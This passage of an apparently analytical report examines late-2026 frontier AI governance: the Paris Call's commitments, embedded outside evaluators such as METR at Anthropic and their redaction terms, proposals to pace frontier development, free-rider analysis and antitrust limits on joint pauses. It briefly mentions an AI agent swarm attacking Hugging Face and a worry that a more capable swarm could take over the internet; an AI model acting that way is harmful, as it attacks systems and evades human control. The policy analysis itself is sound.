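| Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
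| Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | The same companies without Sakana AI |

The Dutch government's list is probably the better guide, since the Netherlands was a signatory. The United States and China appear on neither list, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia are missing too. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both this agreement and the White House accord.

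The Paris text promises outside evaluation much more cautiously than the accord does. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The second "appropriate" adds little, but a developer that has never let an outsider test its models could claim that continuing to refuse is consistent with its existing practice. Alder could rely only on "where appropriate", while the Paris text gives a reluctant developer at least two further excuses.

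Another, firmer passage commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognized, with independent third-party evaluation and official oversight. This could become a serious duty in a country whose authorities set such standards, but it requires nothing where they haven't.

On some subjects the Paris Call goes further than the accord. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways to shut them down, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agree to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. But on shared reports of serious incidents, the signatories mostly recognize the value of improvement and agree to explore whether a new mechanism would help. The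 French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

The Paris Call doesn't exclude open-weight models, and several of its signatories, including Mistral AI and Hugging Face, publish or host them. The Call asks developers to preserve the benefits of open development while addressing the danger that users will remove a model's safeguards. It imposes no specific duty on open-weight developers, but they had the chance to sign it. By contrast, according to Nolan's sources, only a handful of companies discussed the August framework.

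### Evaluators inside the companies

The accord's third layer can work only as well as the terms of outsiders' access allow. Amodei had proposed stronger terms earlier in September, as part of a plan to slow the development of frontier AI. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for anyone else.

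Anthropic first gave access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced the access and explained that the company wants to be accountable for its safety decisions but can't publish all the evidence behind them, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can see the evidence and tell the public what follows from it. Anthropic's criteria include expertise and independence, which rules out evaluators who own shares in the company.

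In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The two companies' terms differ on several points.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access and scope | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and a workspace | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
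| Right to publish | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Each publishes independently |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delays | METR's first report appeared three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI can request them |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) confirms that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish, and it was in early discussions with Hugging Face. A company could therefore satisfy the accord's third layer with an evaluator that has much less freedom than METR has at Anthropic.

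OpenAI's arrangement brings in more organizations, so a mistake or a lenient judgment by one of them matters less. Its weakness is that OpenAI has a say in the scope of each evaluation. An evaluator limited to an agreed scope can miss a problem that one with an employee's access would be more likely to notice by accident. Agreed scopes are also useful, because they let a specialist study one question in depth without access to the company's whole system.

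A right to request delays is formally weaker than a right to impose them, but an evaluator that hopes to work with OpenAI again has some reason to agree to a request. A report on a model is most useful before the model is released. Delaying the report by even a few weeks could mean that the public reads about a problem only after millions of people have started using the model.

On November 5, METR published its first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the redacted material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

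For the November report, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. This was a broader power than some news reports had suggested. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), for example, described a power to redact "certain sensitive findings". METR's main protection was the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR used that right and included a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

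Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A detailed account of how it uses AI to speed up research would be valuable to competitors, and a company that wants the whole industry to slow down has good reason not to publish one. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, so safety and self-interest both favor them.

Anthropic does worse on the substitution test here. Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step" in verifying any promise to slow down. If OpenAI promised to slow down and then withheld most of the evidence that its evaluators had found informative, Anthropic would probably want more proof. Anthropic could trust METR's judgment, but METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Readers who disagree with METR's interpretation can't check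 it against the redacted evidence.

METR's position inside both companies offers a partial solution. If both allowed it, METR could compare their evidence privately and report whether each was keeping a shared promise, without passing either company's secrets to the other. This would rely heavily on one small nonprofit, and a mistake by its staff would affect the evidence about both companies. Another option is to show the full reports to a public authority, as the nuclear operators' institute has sometimes shown its plant assessments to the regulator.

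In a mid-September article, published before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges argued that METR cannot meaningfully check Anthropic because it is too close to the company, is too thinly staffed, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The first objection rests partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

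Social ties can make an evaluator lenient without any dishonesty, for the same reason that people in the lawsuit experiments found their own side's arguments more persuasive. These ties are hard to avoid because few people are qualified to assess a frontier model, and many of them know one another. Using several evaluators, as OpenAI does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The staff shortage is easier to fix, because METR can hire more people and Anthropic can admit them.

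Gyges's most serious complaint is that a company can revoke an evaluator's access. Supervisors in banks work for the government, and a bank can't remove them after an unwelcome report. But Anthropic can end METR's access or decline to renew it, and METR's main recourse would be to tell the public. That would embarrass Anthropic, which has heavily promoted independent evaluation, so METR has some leverage. An evaluator would have less leverage over a company that had never promised employee-like access, and the accord would let that company hire a different evaluator.

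## Proposals to slow frontier AI: what leaders ask of everyone and what they do themselves

Outside evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down only after it makes one. Between July and December 2026, people at the leading AI developers repeatedly called for the whole industry to slow down, while their companies kept developing AI, with some interruptions.

### From the employees' statement to a proposed law

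On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several AI developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. A first-day copy of the signatory list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, but their signatures didn't commit their employers to anything.

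OpenAI slowed down first, since the attack was its own failure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. In early September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the employees' statement, argued that no developer should keep scaling up as fast as possible. On the same day, OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday (Constantin, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, 2026). Altman then told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with its rivals (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

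The same month, Amodei (2026) set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that AI was speeding up AI development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan moved from embedded evaluators to common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then to coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

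On November 30, Amodei published the second part of his essay, with five principles for a law. OpenAI published a statement by Altman and Greg Brockman the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a starting point for shared safety standards and favors limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

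### What Amodei asks for and what Anthropic does

| | Amodei's proposal for all frontier developers | Anthropic on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency could lengthen it | 14 days, as an experiment |
| Models that have to wait | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | Each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" |
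| Training new models | Blocked above certain capability levels unless safety and security improve | Pretraining of the next model starts at least six weeks late, in January |
| Who decides | A government agency | Anthropic |

Amodei explained that Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, the initial stage of training a model, because it first wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to work such as alignment. Anthropic had already let in embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

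Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the January run can presumably use better methods than the November run would have.

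Both could be right, because a delay can set a company back six weeks and still give the public very little extra time. But the forecast measures only time, so it would miss the public benefit if Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to one model after another. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait over the same period would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock, using the group's model, find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model,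 which is only slightly worse.

On these figures, even the full 60 days would gain about four months, well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland's group wants a longer wait, limits on the computing power companies use for AI research, and, if possible, an international deal.

### Is the gap self-exemption?

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to Anthropic too. As of early December 2026, Anthropic had accepted a wait, but no competitor had to wait because of the proposal.

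The gap could still become self-exemption when legislators write the law. Whether a new model has "significantly greater capabilities" depends on what the law compares it with, the developer's own last model or the best in the industry. Anthropic's 14-day rule is similarly unclear. If "the frontier" means the industry's frontier, a new Claude slightly weaker than OpenAI's best model wouldn't have to wait. The July 2023 White House commitments had much the same problem.

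One reason people offer for Anthropic's limited restraint is that a company achieves little by slowing down alone. In June 2026 the company's Anthropic Institute wrote that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. It expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This reason passes the substitution test, because OpenAI could give it just as well and Anthropic could hardly object.

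The other reason is that the world is safer with Anthropic in front. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), argues that stopping alone is a bad bet if you think things have an 80 percent chance of going well when you build the technology quickly and only 60 percent when someone else does. The arithmetic is correct, but OpenAI could make the same argument with the names reversed, and Anthropic would surely reject it. The two companies can't both be right, though each could sincerely believe its own figures, as in the lawsuit experiments.

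In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects to both reasons, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Someone who accepts his estimate of the danger will find it hard to disagree. But his complaint that Anthropic does too little would apply equally if Amodei had never proposed a rule for anyone else.

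OpenAI's conduct raises the same questions. It asks for shared limits while it continues to build, and its summer pause was partly to repair its own faulty controls. When Altman raised a joint slowdown in September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training can free computing power for customers, so pausing then may have been a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than usual. Like Anthropic, though, OpenAI hasn't excused itself from a rule that binds others.

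### What the five-firm model predicts

If the restraint in the five-firm model is a 60-day wait, a firm that waits loses 3 and each of the five firms gains 1. If losses and gains shrink in proportion to the wait, a firm that waits 14 days loses 0.7 and each of the five gains 0.23.

| Who waits | Anthropic gets | Each other firm gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic alone, 14 days | −0.47 | 0.23 |
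| Anthropic alone, 60 days | −2 | 1 |
| All five, 60 days | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic 14 days, the other four 60 | 3.53 | 1.23 |

In the model, a selfish firm acting alone wouldn't wait at all, so Anthropic is doing more than the model predicts. If Anthropic wanted only other firms to wait, it would aim for the outcome in the last row. Amodei's proposed law would make everyone wait 60 days, which is the outcome in the row above. But a selfish firm that saw no chance of an exemption would propose the same law.

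The loss of 0.47 also does not include what Anthropic gains from its reputation. Amodei writes that many recruits join because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If a 14-day wait brings in better researchers, that gain may offset the loss, in which case a selfish firm would adopt the wait too.

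Investors didn't seem alarmed by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it was announced, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had recently dipped below their offering price.

### Telling a conditional cooperator from a free rider

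A firm that cooperates conditionally would do much more if the others did, while a free rider would still do little. Until the others act, the two look the same, because both do little and can both call for strict rules.

If OpenAI adopted a 30-day wait and let evaluators confirm it, a conditional cooperator would lengthen its own wait, while a free rider would find reasons to stay at 14 days. Anthropic could make it easy to tell which it is by naming the companies whose agreement would lead it to wait 60 days. In its scaling policy, Anthropic already promises to match competitors on safety in some circumstances, but only for more advanced models.

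How hard a company's conditions are to meet is also some evidence of whether it is sincere. In June, the Anthropic Institute described a meaningful pause as one by several well-funded developers in more than one country, each able to verify that the others had paused. That would probably require Chinese companies to take part, and a firm could use such a condition as an excuse for not pausing for years. The law that Amodei proposed in November would need only the American government to act. A company looking for an excuse would have had little reason to make its condition easier to meet, so the change counts somewhat in Anthropic's favor.

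Evaluators could also find out how much the restraint slows Anthropic. If Anthropic normally spends two weeks testing a new model before its researchers use it, the 14-day wait adds no delay. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. METR's staff inside the company might be able to settle this by comparing the delay with earlier schedules, if Anthropic let them publish the answer.

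A company's lobbying on the bill would be better evidence of whether it is free riding than any essay. A free rider would support the 60-day rule in public while lobbying for a definition that excludes its own models. So far, Amodei has taken two positions that such a firm would probably avoid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and as saying that obeying the new law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

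If Anthropic refused to wait longer than 14 days while its rivals did nothing, or dropped the wait altogether, that would not show whether it is a conditional cooperator or a free rider. Either kind of company could do both.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. According to Kahn's (2026) summary in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Sacks thinks Anthropic uses fear of AI to get rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate startups and open models. He also expects a federal regulator to create long approval queues and handicap the United States against China. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic's approach to drug companies designing an approval process so costly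 that cheap generic drugs never reach the market.

Amodei replied on X in August that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He mentioned the exemptions for small developers in California's laws and the stricter tests that Anthropic wants for the most advanced models. He added that Anthropic's preferred version of the employees' proposal would slow only the very best models and exempt companies that are catching up. He acknowledged that this exemption is Anthropic's own reading of the proposal.

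The waiting period mostly supports Amodei. Suppose a leader's models are four months ahead of a challenger's, and only the leader has to wait 60 days before using a new model for research. The leader's advantage in research tools then shrinks from four months to about two. If the challenger overtakes the leader, the challenger has to wait instead. But this holds only if the law compares models across the industry. If it compares each model with the same developer's previous one, both companies wait and the gap stays at four months.

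A wait limits research but not sales, so the leader could sell its new model from the first day. It would lose some of its technical lead but no revenue at first. Amodei's claim that slowing the best models hurts the leaders' business is therefore true in the long run but less so in the first months after a release.

Sacks has a stronger case on the other principles. Amodei wants mandatory testing by the government or licensed organizations, and he wants the government to be able to block both releases and training. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June framework, would require frontier developers to "publish regular risk reports" and engage independent evaluators. Like the fixed costs of complying with California's law, these duties would be hardest on a company that has just reached the frontier.

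Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier and says he wants rules that leave room for them. But an open model may fail a test that an equally capable closed one passes, because users can strip its safeguards after downloading it. A rule that reflects this difference in risk isn't automatically unfair, though it would still keep some cheap competitors out of the market, as Sacks fears, whatever Anthropic's motives are.

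So the proposals would burden the leaders more than companies well behind them, but might protect the leaders from companies close behind. The amount of protection would depend on details that Amodei's outline leaves to legislators, such as what counts as a frontier model and how long a test may take.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

American antitrust law makes it dangerous for five companies to sign a contract for a joint 60-day wait, even if they all prefer one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, a method called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without considering any justification, and agreements between competitors to limit their output ordinarily fall into that category.

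Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might treat a joint pause as such a limit. Arguing that the pause made AI safer might not help, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient about AI, because its risks could be catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company that relied on such leniency could face years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. State attorneys general could also sue even if the federal government chose not to.

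The danger of a proposal to slow AI depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a safety test, other developers pause work on similar models, and all resume once they meet defined safety thresholds.

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
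| Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with one another | High, and possibly illegal per se |

The legally safest version also does the least to solve the prisoner's dilemma. A joint pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for leaving, all of which help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. The all-or-nothing clause in the five-firm model would help a plaintiff in the same way. Even a public promise by Anthropic to wait 60 days if OpenAI and Google do might look like an offer to restrict output, so its lawyers may object to the statement that would best show it was cooperating conditionally.

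Antitrust law makes it hard for Anthropic to get its rivals to wait too, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days. A company is free to wait 60 days on its own, because a decision made without competitors isn't an agreement.

Lawyers see two main ways to address the antitrust risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. In new guidelines, the agencies could specify when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. That would help, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits. Congress could also require developers to stop at specified capability levels. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a legal command isn't conspiring with its competitors, but he thinks it the least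 likely in the near term.

He opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. If five companies agree to release fewer models, the world may be safer, but the companies may also be able to charge more for the models they have. A statute would at least let people outside the industry decide which restraints to allow, and it would remove Anthropic's best reason for stopping at 14 days.
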